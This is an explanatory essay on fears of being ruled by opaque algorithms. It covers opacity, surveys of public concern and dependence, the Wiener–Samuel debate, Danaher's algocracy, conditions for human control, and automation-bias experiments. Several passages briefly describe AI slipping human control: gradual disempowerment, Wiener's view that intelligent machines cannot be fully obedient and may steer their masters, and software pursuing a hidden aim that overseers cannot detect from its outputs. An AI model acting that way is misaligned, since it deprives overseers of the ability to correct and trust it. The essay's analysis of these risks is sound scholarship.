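# Losing control over algorithms that people rely on and do not understand

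## What do people fear when they fear being ruled by algorithms?

An algorithm is a set of exact steps for turning an input into an output. Computers running algorithms now do a good deal of work that clerks, editors and dispatchers used to do, such as ranking social media posts, checking benefit claims for errors, flagging suspicious card payments and suggesting diagnoses. Some of these programs would fit on one page, while others, such as the large language models behind chatbots like ChatGPT, contain billions of numbers that no programmer chose by hand. Many people fear ending up governed by such systems because they rely on them and cannot tell how they work.

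A driver who uses navigation software to get to work relies on an algorithm she cannot see. The software holds a map with an estimated travel time for every stretch of road, and the algorithm searches for the route with the lowest total time. When traffic slows and the estimates change, it searches again. If the software directs her off the motorway, she does not know whether there is an accident ahead, whether the estimate is based on old data, or whether the company has its own reason for keeping her off that road. A system is opaque when the people it affects cannot see its workings or cannot follow them.

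After a few years she may also have developed dependence, which means that giving up her reliance would leave her worse off or would be impossible. She might lose only ten minutes by switching off the phone if she still remembers the old route, but she would lose her work if she drives for a delivery firm that hands out jobs through the app.

Agency is the ability to form one's own aims and act on them. Someone who follows a navigation app has agency as long as she decides where to go and whether to go at all. Control is the ability to set attainable goals, change them, and reliably achieve them. By this definition she has a fair amount of control too, because she picks the destination, can change it halfway, and nearly always arrives, even though she has no idea how the software found the route. But she has no say over the people who run the software. They could change how it weighs her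 time against other people's convenience tomorrow, and she would probably never notice. Political philosophers call her position domination, which means being subject to a power that can interfere at will, whether or not it does.

### Why people cannot see in

Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguishes three sources of opacity in systems that classify and rank, such as spam filters, search engines, card-fraud detection and credit scoring.

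People may not understand an algorithm because a company or a state deliberately keeps it secret. A credit-scoring firm may refuse to publish a formula that any student could follow, because rivals would copy it or applicants would learn to game it. Another reason is a lack of technical knowledge. If a court orders an agency to hand over the several thousand lines of code that check benefit claims, a claimant who cannot read code is no better off than before.

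Complexity at scale is harder to deal with. A simple spam filter that learns from examples gives a numerical weight to each of many thousands of words, then classifies an email by adding up the weights of the words in it. An engineer can print out every weight but may still be unable to give the sender a reason that a person would recognise as one, because the result came from hundreds of small weights combined.

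An algorithm can be hard to understand because it is secret, because people lack the training to read it, or because it is too complicated, and each problem needs a different remedy. Disclosure ends secrecy but does not help people who cannot read the code. They can hire an expert to read it, but even an expert may not understand a system that has learned its own weights. The organisations that run these systems have a motive to blur secrecy with complexity, since "nobody can explain it" is a more comfortable answer than "we will not show you". An outside auditor with full access to a complicated model and its training could understand it about as well as the company's own engineers. If no auditor has that access, the obstacle is secrecy, however complicated the model is.

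Whether a system is opaque depends on who is looking and what they want to know. *On the opacity of deep neural networks* (2024), a paper in the Canadian Journal of Philosophy, quotes Burrell's description of opacity, in which a person who receives a system's output rarely has any concrete sense of how or why the system produced it. The paper adds that in one sense deep neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI, "are not opaque at all".

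### Five claims inside one fear

Seeing how an algorithm works would not be enough to give people control over it. For *The Future of Human Agency*, Pew Research Center asked experts in 2022 whether people would control the important decisions in their lives by 2035. Andrew Nachison of the National Community Reinvestment Coalition answered that "transparency is not the same as agency". In his example, new laws might let a borrower learn exactly how software reached its decision on her mortgage, but she would still have no power over the decision.

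So opacity is only part of what worries people. The rest of the fear breaks down into at least five claims.

- People defer to the system. They accept its output without enough checking, even when it is wrong, a tendency that researchers call automation bias. The driver follows the prompt onto a flooded road.
- People lose skills. Once a machine has taken over a task, they forget how to do it, or never learn. This is deskilling, and the driver has suffered it if she can no longer cross her own town with the phone off.
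- The system steers people towards ends that somebody else chose. The usual suspect is the recommender system, software that selects and ranks what each user sees.
- People cannot appeal. They lack contestability, the practical ability to challenge a decision and have it changed. A complaints address that nobody answers does not count.
- People cannot leave. There is no other provider, or no fallback, meaning a simpler or manual way of doing the work when the main system fails or somebody switches it off.

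Any of these can be true while the others are false. When a scoring program denies a woman a loan, nobody will hear her case, but she hasn't deferred to the program or forgotten how to do anything. A video feed may steer a man every evening even though he could easily delete the app. Many adults have forgotten how to do long division because they use calculators, but hardly any of them feel ruled by calculators. A nurse may distrust a warning system and check every alert herself, yet still have to use the system because her hospital uses it.

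The claims can reinforce one another. Losing skills makes it harder to leave, and people who cannot leave have less leverage when they complain. Some researchers suggest that people could lose influence over society step by step as AI replaces them, without any sudden takeover, a hypothesis they call gradual disempowerment. But each step in such an argument needs its own evidence. Evidence that drivers accept bad directions, for example, does not show that anyone has lost the power to choose differently.

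Some of the fear concerns the people and institutions that control the algorithms. Peter Lunenfeld, a professor of design and media arts at UCLA, told Pew Research Center that AI is less likely to take control by itself than to be controlled by existing powers from the start. Ben Waber, who runs a behavioural analytics company, made a similar point about credit ratings and search engines: for decades, the people they affect have had little ability to question them, and the humans in charge have been those with power inside the organisations. Aram Sinnreich of American University suspected that black-box systems are attractive partly because they let institutions avoid accountability. Pew grouped all these remarks under experts who expected no gain in individual control, so they illustrate the argument but can't show how many experts hold it. If they are right, "ruled by algorithms" mostly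 means ruled by lenders, platforms and agencies through algorithms. This differs from the fear that a system might act against everyone's wishes, including its owners'.

### How common the fear is

Surveys show general unease about AI in the United States. According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), 52% of U.S. adults in June 2026 felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 9% felt more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, rose to 52% in 2023, and has barely changed since. Among adults under 30, however, it rose from 39% in 2024 to 55% in 2026. Chatbot use also grew, from 33% of American adults in 2024 to 49% in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

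"Concern" covers more than loss of control, though. In the June survey, 71% expected AI to leave the country with fewer jobs over the next 20 years, and a person who fears for her job may not care much who controls the software.

Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reported that a majority of Americans believe they have little or no control over whether AI is part of their lives. A news account of the survey, *Pew research americans want ai out of their personal lives*, put the share at 57% and reported that 61% wanted more control over the use of AI in their daily lives. A later Associated Press-NORC poll, from October 2026, asked a different question but also found concern about control. About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Most Americans say AI is developing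 too fast, poll finds* (2026). The article quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver, as saying, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it".

People also object to some uses more than others. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 60% of adults were uncomfortable with AI for healthcare tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, while 30% were comfortable. Respondents were generally open to AI handling administrative and medical tasks, but largely wanted human oversight, meaning that a person monitors the system and can correct, override or stop it. They were least willing to accept AI deciding health insurance claims, which is also the use where a patient is most likely to want to contest the decision.

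It is much less clear whom people would trust to control algorithms. In Pew's February survey, 67% of respondents had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use it responsibly.

Some of the more striking headlines about fear of AI need discounting. Chapman University in California has polled Americans about their fears since 2014, and in 2026 AI entered its top ten for the first time. Popular Science reported that 51.9% of respondents feared that AI would harm the political process, which ranked third, and 49.7% feared that it would hurt the economy. The survey's margin of error is 3.79 percentage points, so the order from third place to tenth is unreliable. Neither question concerns people's control over their own lives. Both were also new, so how they would have scored in 2025 is unknown.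 That year, *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025) asked about AI replacing people in the workforce, which frightened 49.2%.

Chapman interviewed 1,221 adults over two weeks in April 2026. Among those who used AI at least once a week, 46% feared harm to the political process, compared with 55% of those who never used it, according to the Greek news site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*. Using AI may calm people, or frightened people may avoid it. The data can't show which, as the reporter David Brancaccio acknowledged in Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most*. Separating the two explanations would require following the same people as they take up AI, or assigning some of them to use it.

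*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 1,505 adults by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 1,163 of whom used large language models. Of those users, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on the models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, 22% had felt manipulated, and 51% had felt lazy at least some of the time. In the center's January 2025 poll of 500 users, *Close encounters of the AI kind* (2025), 33% had felt too dependent and 21% manipulated. The rise in felt dependence is only slightly larger than chance would produce between samples of these sizes, and the share who had felt manipulated hardly changed.

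Rainie and Anderson put the questions about society to all 1,505 adults, and the answers were more pessimistic. About 55% were not confident that people will keep the ability to think critically, while 15% were confident. Yet when users were asked about their own critical thinking, 42% said AI had improved it and 8% said AI had made it worse. Most users may be right about themselves and too pessimistic about everyone else, or they may overrate themselves, and we can't tell which from a poll.

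### Fear of dependence against dependence

For the first Public Record survey by Anthropic (2026), the AI company that makes the chatbot Claude, the polling firm YouGov questioned 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over online in November and December 2025. Cognitive dependency, which Anthropic describes as AI leaving people unable to think for themselves, worried 56% of them. Only job loss worried more, at 64%. Respondents selected the harms that concerned them personally and rated each on a five-point scale. The threshold for counting someone as worried was low, since Anthropic included everyone who answered "somewhat worried" or higher.

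Anthropic also asked how much disruption people would feel if AI became unavailable tomorrow. Roughly a fifth of those worried about dependency expected significant disruption, compared with roughly a third of the 44% who were not worried. That works out to about 11% of all respondents who feared dependency and expected significant disruption, about 15% who expected it but were not worried about dependency, and about 45% who were worried but did not expect significant disruption. Anthropic concludes that the fear is so far mostly anticipatory.

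That may be right, but differences in how often people use AI would produce much the same numbers. Among people who use AI daily at work, 46% worry about dependency, compared with 62% of those who never use it there. People who don't use AI have little to miss if it disappears, so they make up more of the worried group and lower its disruption figure, whatever anyone fears. A better test would compare worried and unworried people who use AI equally often.

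The two questions also measure different things. Expected disruption is a rough gauge of dependence, while the fear was about losing the ability to think. A programmer who loses these tools may have a terrible week but reason as well as ever. A student who has never had to build an argument alone may expect no disruption because she doesn't realize she lacks the skill. Some of the worry may also be about other people. Teachers are among the most worried occupations, and in an earlier Anthropic study of 81,000 Claude users they were 2.5 to 3 times as likely as average to report having seen cognitive atrophy at first hand, presumably in their students. The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*, which reproduces the company's charts, shows that the share who are worried ranges from 39% among construction workers to 61% in arts, design and education.

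Wording can change these results a lot. In the same charts, a rogue AI that destroys civilisation ranks last among the 20 harms on Anthropic's list, with 27% worried. In September 2026 a CBS News poll, *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people, though even more worry about people using the models to harm others. The two surveys were ten months apart, and opinions may have changed with the news. But harming people is also much less extreme than ending civilisation, and nobody can say how much of the gap comes from people changing their minds.

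Anthropic sells one of the products in question, so it benefits from a finding that fear of dependence exceeds dependence itself. I see no need to suspect the raw numbers, since YouGov did the fieldwork and Anthropic published some unwelcome results, including that only 15% of Americans trust AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used.

 Still, Anthropic set the threshold for "worried" and chose the word "anticipatory", and another team might have chosen differently.

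Every figure here also comes from people reporting on themselves, and they are badly placed to judge how algorithms affect them. In Pew's February survey, 10% of adults were not sure whether they had ever read an AI summary at the top of their search results. People will not feel manipulated when a feed steers them skilfully, and they may feel manipulated when they have only received a bad answer. Feeling in control is equally unreliable as evidence. Rich Miller, a technology executive who answered Pew Research Center's questions in 2022, expected AI products to offer users an "illusion of control" because it helps adoption. Researchers have to give people wrong advice and count who takes it to learn how far they defer, and take the system away and watch them work to learn what skill they have lost.

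## Must people understand a system to control it?

The fear of being ruled by machines is much older than the computer. In June 1863 a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter in which Samuel Butler, later a well-known novelist, applied Darwin's theory of evolution to machines. Butler wrote that machines were improving far faster than animals or plants, and that people were giving them a power of self-regulation that would one day do for them what intellect does for humans. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since machines would need people to feed, repair and build them.

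Butler, who was at least half joking, ended by arguing that people should destroy every machine at once. If they replied that this was impossible, he wrote, that would prove their servitude had already begun.

Depending on machines does not in itself mean being ruled by them. A city cannot do without its sewers, but nobody thinks the sewers rule it. Butler also said that machines depended on people for the survival of their kind, so by his reasoning the machines were just as enslaved as their makers. Dependence becomes rule only when someone or something can exploit it to get what it wants, and Butler's machines want nothing. His picture of people as contented livestock is harder to dismiss, because people, like well-kept horses, could have nothing to complain about and still have no say in anything.

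### Too fast to correct

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), returned to Butler's warning a century later. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the assumption that people can always intervene in a machine they have made. He accepted that people might eventually understand any machine they built. But because a machine works faster than they do, he argued, they may understand what it did only long after it has finished, when it is too late for their criticism to be useful.

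Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers (draughts). A simple version scores each possible move by adding up weighted factors, such as pieces gained and freedom to move, and plays the move with the highest score. A learning version also adjusts the weights between games to best fit the games it won as opposed to those it lost. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of this, such programs could clearly outplay the person who had programmed them.

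An off switch is not enough, because somebody has to know when to use it. Wiener compared the operator to a patient with ataxia, whose muscles work but who cannot stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it has started, they should be sure that its purpose is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel, the IBM computer scientist who had written the best-known checkers program, replied in the journal Science that September. He wrote that a machine "does not possess a will", in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that any intentions a machine seems to have are its programmer's, or follow from them by rules the programmer set.

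Even if Samuel is right that machines have no will, Wiener's problem remains. Wiener described a bottle factory programmed for maximum output, whose owner goes bankrupt because he learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory has no will, and its owner is ruined because the program does exactly what he specified. Samuel's phrase about intentions that follow by rule also covers a great deal. He chose the rule by which his program adjusted its weights, but not the weights themselves, and he could not have listed in advance the moves they would produce. The gap between what programmers specify and what they can predict has widened since. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) explains that programmers who train software to recognise horses in pictures do not know exactly what it does, and can only watch whether its success rate goes up.

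Wiener's argument has a weakness too. He wanted human understanding of machines to keep pace with their performance, but his examples only support a need for timely information about what a machine is doing to the world, which people can often get without looking inside it. The owner of the bottle factory needed to count the bottles in the warehouse every week and compare the count with his sales, which he could do without knowing how the machinery worked. Ataxia is likewise a lack of information about where one's limbs are, and most people stand up without knowing anything about the nerves involved. Timely information is still hard to get when the machine acts in milliseconds or its effects take years to appear.

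In comments on an earlier paper of Wiener's, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's later worries an "almost paranoid obsession" and judged them largely unjustified. He admitted that computers had moved into work that Wiener once thought beyond them, but he still believed that the danger lay in human failings. That view is useful for assigning blame, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to shut a system down.

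### Danaher's threat of algocracy

Wiener and Samuel argued about whether people can stop a machine in time. When governments use algorithms to make decisions that citizens must obey, those decisions have to be legitimate as well as controllable. John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms structure and limit what people can do, much as prices do in a market and regulations do in a bureaucracy. A tax office that lets software pick whom to audit is already partly algocratic.

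Danaher builds his argument on an older one by the political philosopher David Estlund about rule by the knowledgeable, or epistocracy:

1. Some outcomes of public decisions are better than others, whatever procedure led to them, and people should judge the legitimacy of a procedure against those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at knowing which outcomes these are.
3. If such people exist, procedures are more likely to be legitimate when they hold all or most of the authority.
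4. So legitimate government is more likely when authority lies with a knowledgeable elite.

Estlund thinks something has gone wrong by step 4. In his view the procedures that bind people must also be justifiable to them by reasons they can follow, and experts may be unable to supply such reasons, even to themselves. Danaher's point is that governments may favour algorithms on the same grounds as experts, because they are faster or more accurate, and run into the same trouble in a worse form. His own argument continues the numbering:

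5. Legitimate decision-making must allow people to take part in it and to understand it.
6. Growing reliance on algocratic systems reduces the scope for both.
7. So that reliance threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Amazon's warehouses illustrate step 6. For centuries people stored similar things together, and anyone could learn the system. Amazon's software puts each item wherever there is free shelf space, so books may sit beside kitchenware, and workers can't find anything unless the software gives them a route. The workers know why items are stored this way and roughly how the system works, but nobody could run it by hand.

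Danaher says a rough grasp like that is not enough for a citizen. A taxpayer who knows only that the software picks likely evaders cannot challenge the factors that led it to pick him. Danaher does not ask that the taxpayer follow every line of the program, but he also does not think governments can easily insist on simpler software. Companies and agencies protect their secrets, programs that learn from data produce rules nobody wrote, and programmers build new programs on old ones written by other teams, so the result depends on all of those programs together.

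Even if the threat is real, Danaher doubts that people could resist it by dismantling the systems, because the technology is everywhere and people hardly notice it. He also doubts that they should, because software helps understaffed tax offices catch more evasion, and a well-designed program might treat minorities more fairly than officials with unconscious biases, although programmers can build the same biases into the code.

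The alternative is to keep the systems and find a way for people to stay involved, and Danaher considers four. The first is human review, but reviewers cannot assess a system that no human can interpret. When they can interpret it, citizens end up deferring to them, which brings back rule by experts. The second is to sharpen people's minds with drugs or implants, but even if these existed and everybody had them, nobody could follow billions of data points. The third is for citizens to film and record the authorities, but recordings of officials do not explain a program. The fourth is to give each citizen a personal algorithm that interprets the others. Citizens would probably have to trust whoever built theirs, and in the chess teams of humans and computers that Danaher cites, the strongest human players did worse because they second-guessed the machine. He suggests that legal review combined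 with some form of enhancement might work, but has little hope that it will arrive in time.

The argument depends mostly on step 5, which links understanding a system to taking part in decisions about it. People can do either without the other. Citizens can vote on a tax reform that few of them understand, and a prisoner may understand the parole rules without having had any part in making them. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* draws on the political thinker Hannah Arendt to argue for participation in its own right. Even unbiased algorithms would leave people fewer occasions to meet as equals, exchange arguments and decide something together, and making the algorithms readable would not bring those occasions back.

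Step 6 also needs a comparison with human decisions. Few people understood how a tax office chose its audits when clerks made the choice. Danaher concedes that deference to experts is already normal, and replies that people should overcome it if they can. That is a reasonable ideal, but most existing government also falls short of it, so the argument shows less about algorithms in particular than it first appears to. The argument also concerns only public decisions backed by force, so it doesn't settle whether a driver must understand her navigation app.

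### The kind master

In *Republicanism* (1997), the political philosopher Philip Pettit imagines a slave who, like Butler's horses, is treated well. His master never beats him, gives him few orders and lets him come and go. Pettit still considers the slave unfree, because the master could interfere at any time, for any reason or none, and the slave has to live with that in mind and stay in favour. Pettit calls this condition domination. Someone who equates freedom with being left alone would have to call the same slave largely free.

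The example shows why people can still object to a platform or a scoring system that serves them well. It also shows that understanding would help them little, since a slave who could predict his master's every mood would still be a slave. His position would change if there were a check on the master that he, or somebody on his side, could actually use.

With software, it is less obvious who the master is. It could be the machine. Wiener suggested that a clever Greek slave in ancient Rome must often have steered his duller master. He expected the same of intelligent machines, because he thought nothing could be both completely intelligent and completely obedient. For Pettit, though, only an agent can dominate, whether a person or a group acting as one. Researchers disagree about whether software can ever be an agent. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, are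 willing to treat an AI as setting goals if its behaviour is directed enough towards them. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, hold that machines only execute processes and cannot decide anything. The dispute matters for AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks, but hardly for a benefits calculator, which nobody thinks has goals.

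Another possible answer is that nobody is in charge. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) traces this idea to that decade and describes how the critic Lewis Mumford came to see modern technology as a "megamachine", a combination of technology and bureaucracy that even the managers who are supposed to run it cannot control. The piles of programs that Danaher describes, written by different teams, are a present-day version.

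But people can control a system they cannot explain. A bank that cannot say why its software rejected an applicant can still overrule the software, replace it or switch it off, though the applicant cannot. In most ordinary cases, then, the master is the organisation that can change or withdraw the system, and it remains responsible even if nobody knows how the system works. Mumford's answer applies only where no one could stop the system without intolerable consequences.

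### Relying on what one does not understand

The first argument against requiring people to understand a system is that everyone understands so little. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have checked all of it alone. He concluded that it can be rational to take an expert's word without having the evidence oneself, and that a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would have fewer and worse-founded beliefs.

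Alex John London made a similar case for medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they still prescribe lithium as a mood stabiliser without a settled explanation of why it works. They relied on what happened to patients, and plausible theories of how treatments work have often turned out to be wrong. London therefore prefers careful tests of a diagnostic program's accuracy to an account of its reasoning.

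Human judgment is opaque too. A radiologist who has looked at 50,000 scans may be unable to say what made one of them look wrong. Wood and Rebera count this as a strength of human judges, and they want people to oversee machines partly because good judgment cannot be written down as rules. It would be odd to admire this quality in an officer and reject a program for it. One can question the officer, and her answers may be useful, but she may have come up with those reasons after she decided.

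This reply is strong, but it depends on two things that medicine has and many algorithms lack. One is tested reliability. Suppose testers run a program on 1,000 cases and find no errors. If its true error rate were 0.3%, the chance of finding none would be 0.997^1000, or about 5%. The test is therefore good evidence that the rate is below roughly 0.3%, but not that it is zero. A system that handles a million cases a year could pass this test and still get 3,000 of them wrong.

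Even that holds only if the test cases resemble the real ones and the program stays the same. Aspirin is the same molecule it was during the trials, but a software company may replace its program every few weeks. Wood and Rebera point out that a retrained system can be obsolete before anyone has finished reviewing it. A program with a blind spot can also harm more patients than a doctor with one, because it makes the same mistake in every hospital that bought it, with no differing second opinion to expose the mistake.

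The reply also requires that someone be answerable. People can trust a pill they don't understand partly because its maker can't quietly change the recipe, regulators can order it off the market, and courts can award damages. Hardwig's physicists are answerable too, since they can lose their reputations. Answerability protects the patient as a check on the master would protect Pettit's slave, and she doesn't need to understand chemistry to have that protection. The comparison with medicine fails when a company tests its own product, keeps the results to itself and disclaims all liability, even if the product is accurate.

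### Four conditions of control

If understanding does not give people control, something else must. Chin and colleagues name four requirements for control, which here means setting attainable goals and reliably achieving them.

- The people in control can set goals and reset them.
- They have a working loop of sensing, deciding and acting, which repeats until the goal is met.
- They have enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. Chin and colleagues take this from the cybernetician W. Ross Ashby, who called it requisite variety. In the simplest case, if a firm faces nine kinds of disruption, each needing its own response, and it has only three responses, it can handle at most three of the nine.
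- The goals of the parts fit the goals of the whole, and the parts do not work against one another.

People can control a system without understanding how it works. For example, someone who uses a thermostat to keep an office within two degrees of 20°C needs an accurate thermometer and a heater strong enough for the weather, but doesn't need to know how either works.

Chin and colleagues let what counts as attainable and reliable depend on context and on whoever sets the goals, which is a weakness in their definition. Butler's domesticated humans would count as being in control if they wanted only food and warmth and got both every day. Chin and colleagues can reply that they list replacing productive goals with unproductive ones as a failure in setting goals. But someone then has to judge which goals are productive, and people who fear being steered by software will not want its owner to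 do so.

Chin and colleagues use a delivery company as one of their examples, which can be extended to a system that nobody at the company can inspect. Suppose the company rents route-planning software from a vendor who keeps the program secret. The company wants 95% of parcels to arrive on time and no driver to work more than ten hours a day.

The firm can set those goals without knowing how the program works, but changing them later may be harder. If it decides in December that medicines should go first, it needs a setting that does this, permission to reorder the stops by hand, or another vendor, none of which it would get by reading the code.

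The loop needs measurements. Scanners record each delivery and time clocks record each shift. A dispatcher compares these figures with the targets and changes a route when they fall short. She can do this without seeing inside the software, as long as the figures are independent of it. If the only punctuality report comes from the vendor's own program, the firm is relying on the vendor to assess its own work. The dispatcher must also correct problems before they do too much damage. A bad route shows up by evening as a few hundred late parcels, which the firm can survive.

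Wood and Rebera give a higher-stakes example of the same loop. A security tool wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an officer checks the video, sees no weapon and takes no action. She can correct the error without knowing what caused it because she has separate evidence and time to use it. If the same tool were part of a weapon that fires by itself, she would have neither. The example is invented, and the mistake is conveniently visible on video, but it isolates what the officer needed to correct the error.

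A firm's ability to handle disturbances depends partly on spare resources. When snow closes a bridge or the vendor's servers fail, the firm needs extra vans, drivers who know the streets and a printed list of addresses. It can rehearse a bridge closure by giving the software a map with the bridge removed. Inspecting the program becomes useful for events nobody has thought of. An engineer who could read the program might notice, for instance, that it has no way to represent a closed road, years before a closure revealed the problem.

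Looking inside a system helps most with checking its alignment. The vendor's program might minimise fuel, which on most days also gets parcels delivered on time. As long as the two aims produce the same routes, the firm cannot tell from the routes which aim the program has. The routes differ only on unusual days, when the aim matters. Or the program might have learned from past records to give the worst routes to drivers who rarely complain. The firm's averages would look fine, and it could find the pattern in the results only if it thought to compare workloads driver by driver, whereas someone reading the program or its training data might notice it without looking for it. With simple software, the stated aim may be visible in a few lines of code. With a system that has learned millions of weights, even full access may not reveal the aim, and the firm has to fall back on varying the inputs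 and watching for odd results.

So the firm can meet most of the requirements without looking inside the system. It lacks something important only if the system has a hidden aim that matches the firm's in every case the firm has observed.

The driver's position is different, and Chin and colleagues stress that control always belongs to someone in particular. She did not choose the targets and cannot reset them. She can tell that a route is impossible but cannot act on it. A printout of the program would not let her do any of these things. She doesn't understand her truck's brakes either, and Chin and colleagues note that a driver can only check them, use them and report a fault. That is enough to give her control over the brakes, provided that the maintenance crew acts on the report.

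## Do people follow automated advice when it is wrong?

A dispatcher can catch a bad route without knowing how her routing software works, but only if she compares its routes with her own delivery figures. People who have every means of controlling a system may still not be in the habit of using them because of automation bias, which means accepting a machine's output with too little checking.

### How checking stops

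Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. In a widely cited 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey explained it in terms of attention. Their explanation would apply to a pharmacist whose computer warns her about dangerous drug combinations.

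A pharmacist uses a program that warns her about dangerous prescriptions, and for months its warnings are right. She also has phone calls to answer and customers waiting, so her attention shifts to the work that isn't automated. She checks fewer prescriptions herself, or still looks at each one without taking in what it says. If the program then misses a dangerous combination and she hands over the drugs, she commits an error of omission, because she fails to act when no warning prompts her. If it wrongly tells her to halve a dose and she does so, she commits an error of commission by acting on bad advice.

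Paying less attention to a reliable tool and more to neglected work is sensible, and on most days it does no harm, so the habit grows. Parasuraman and Manzey found that people monitored automation less well when several tasks competed for their attention. They found the bias toward following automated advice in experts as well as beginners, and concluded that training and instructions could not prevent it.

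### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists believed an AI system was suggesting a grade for each image, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

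Inexperienced radiologists graded about 80% of images correctly when an automated suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell from 81% to 25% among moderately experienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

These gaps overstate the harm because they compare wrong suggestions with right ones. A radiologist with no suggestion might have graded fewer than 80% correctly. The simulated system was also wrong on 30% of the later images, and *Augmentation or erosion?* cautions against applying the figures directly to practice.

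A newer pilot study, described in AuntMinnie's July 2026 trade-press report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, did include unaided reading. Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers judge mammograms alone and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious regions. The tool missed a cancer in 14 of the 60 cases in the final test set. In those 14 cases, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without the tool to 39% with it.

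Eye-tracking cameras recorded a small drop in attention on those cases. Readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds at a time instead of 0.56. Such small changes seem unlikely to account for the loss of nearly half the cancers. Some readers may have looked at the right spot and passed over it because the tool had not marked it.

The same readers resisted the tool's false alarms. They cleared 39% of the cancer-free cases that the tool had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone. So Chen's team found errors of omission but no general rise in errors of commission. This limits one remedy that Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America, showing users the probability of each output. A probability beside each mark may help readers dismiss weak alarms, but it would not flag the cancers that the tool misses, because the tool puts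 no mark on them.

Experience may also protect people more than Dratsch's figures suggest. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. Where the AI had raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers rated 63% of the scans unremarkable without the AI but only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% unremarkable both times. But each group made only 30 such readings with the AI and 30 without it, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the very experienced readers.

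### Cognitive surrender

A radiologist can check the software's advice against years of training, but people often ask chatbots questions they cannot answer well themselves. The preprint *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) uses the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and reasoning. It distinguishes this from cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over a defined task but stays in charge, as with a calculator.

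They tested the idea with questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which are designed to have a tempting wrong answer. A classic question of this type is how long 100 machines need to make 100 widgets if five machines make five widgets in five minutes. The answer is five minutes, but many people think of 100.

In the first experiment, 359 people answered seven such questions. 121 worked alone, and 238 could consult a chatbot that Shaw and Nave had secretly instructed to answer some questions correctly and others wrongly. People who worked alone got 45.8% right. Those with the chatbot got 71.0% right on questions where it was correct and 31.5% right on questions where it was wrong. They opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they opened it and it was wrong, they followed it 80% of the time.

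The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answer was the tempting one and many people would have given it anyway. Having a faulty chatbot available lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points, although people opened it on only 53% of those questions. If it had no effect when they didn't open it, it lowered accuracy by about 27 points when they did. So the chatbot turned a right answer into a wrong one in roughly a quarter of the cases where people consulted it, which is serious but far below 80%.

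The answers also do not measure how hard anyone thought. Shaw and Nave count every adopted wrong answer as surrender, but some must have come from people who checked and still missed the trap. Shaw and Nave acknowledge that the test measures one specific kind of reasoning and that people may behave differently in a laboratory than at home.

The second experiment gave some participants 30 seconds per question. Under this limit, regular users of the chatbot got 71% right when it was correct and 12% right when it was wrong. People under the same limit got 33% right without it. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers, so they had become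 better at telling good advice from bad, not just more suspicious.

Shaw and Nave introduced the money and the feedback together, so we can't tell from their experiment which of them helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested feedback separately. Participants answered two-choice questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a language model for up to five minutes each. In the first four conversations, the model argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. The fifth conversation measured how much participants still trusted the model.

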